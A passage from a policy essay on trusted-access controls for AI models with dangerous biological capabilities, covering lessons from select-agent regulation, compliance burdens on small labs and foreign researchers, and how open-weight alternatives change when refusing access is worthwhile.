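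Culp's view that there is hardly any evidence of a brain drain is therefore reasonable for the years just after the laws, but the longer trend is less clear. At the end of 2012 the programme had more than 400 registered institutions and over 13,000 people with access. By the end of 2024 the number of institutions had fallen by more than 40%, and the number of people by about a third. Regulation may have driven some away, but funding also changes, and institutions have consolidated or dropped agents they no longer needed. The three institutions that withdrew in 2024 all said they no longer needed the agents.

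These costs do not apply directly to AI. A biologist who applies for a less restricted model does not have to build a secure laboratory or buy animals, but will probably have to wait for approval, document the work and answer questions about flagged requests. The experience with select agents suggests that developers should measure these delays from the start, because years later it will be hard to separate the effect of the rules from everything else that has changed.

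### Small laboratories and researchers abroad

Much of the burden of compliance doesn't depend on the number of users, so it falls hardest on small groups. Suppose a developer requires insider controls that take 200 hours a year to run. That is half an hour per user at a company with 400 users, but 50 hours per user at a laboratory with four. A university could reduce the burden by appointing one person to run the controls for all its laboratories.

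GovAI is particularly concerned about "grey zone" groups, such as hobbyists, new companies and laboratories without proper biosafety resources. Most mean no harm, but they are more likely to have accidents. Requiring a certificate would keep some of them from using powerful models and from getting any safety advice the models might give. If strict terms only drive these groups away, they may continue the same work without oversight. Developers or governments could pay for training, or let these groups use a certified laboratory under supervision.

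Governments in poorer countries may not issue the certificate that researchers need. A developer that accepts only US or European documents would turn away good scientists in places where dangerous infections are most common. It could also accept an equivalent national qualification or an assessment by an international body, but it would need staff who can judge whether a certificate is sound.

Foreign nationals can also lose access because of their legal status or, if they come from a country on the US terrorism list, their nationality. Of the 18 people refused access to select agents in 2024, seven were in the United States unlawfully, the most common reason for refusal. Developers must obey sanctions and export controls, but otherwise they should judge the person and the project rather than nationality. Nationality is a crude sign of intent, and all the laboratory poisoners from Carus's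 catalogue described above had ordinary access to a hospital or university in the country where they worked.

### Users who turn to open-weight models

If a developer refuses someone access to its model, that person may be able to use an open-weight model instead, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that governments have largely neglected the biological risks of these models. Controls on pathogen laboratories have a similar weakness, since many select agents also occur in nature.

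The availability of alternatives changes the earlier calculation about when to exclude someone. Let *p* be the chance that the applicant is malicious and *C* the cost of refusing them. If *H*₁ is the harm they could do with the restricted model, and *H*₂ the harm they could do with the best open alternative, refusal makes sense when:

*p* × (*H*₁ − *H*₂) > *C*

As open models improve, the difference between *H*₁ and *H*₂ shrinks, and so does the benefit of refusing. Refusal may also hinder honest scientists less, because they can do more of the same work with an open model. However, a refused user who runs a model privately leaves no record with any developer. Limited access under close monitoring could therefore be safer than refusal for an applicant who raises only mild doubts.

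Trusted access controls still have some use when open alternatives exist. A malicious user forced to use a weaker model may make more mistakes, and one without technical skill may struggle to run it or remove its safeguards. But developers should check regularly how far open models have caught up, because a restriction that was justified last year may now mostly inconvenience honest scientists.

One response is to control the data that makes biological models dangerous. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a report by the research organisation RAND that recommends protecting certain biological tools and datasets. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, worries more about open tools and data than about those that drug companies already keep private. She would restrict the datasets most prone to misuse to legitimate scientists and leave the rest public.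 This could make future open-weight models less dangerous while slowing research somewhat, but people would still have the data and models they have already downloaded.
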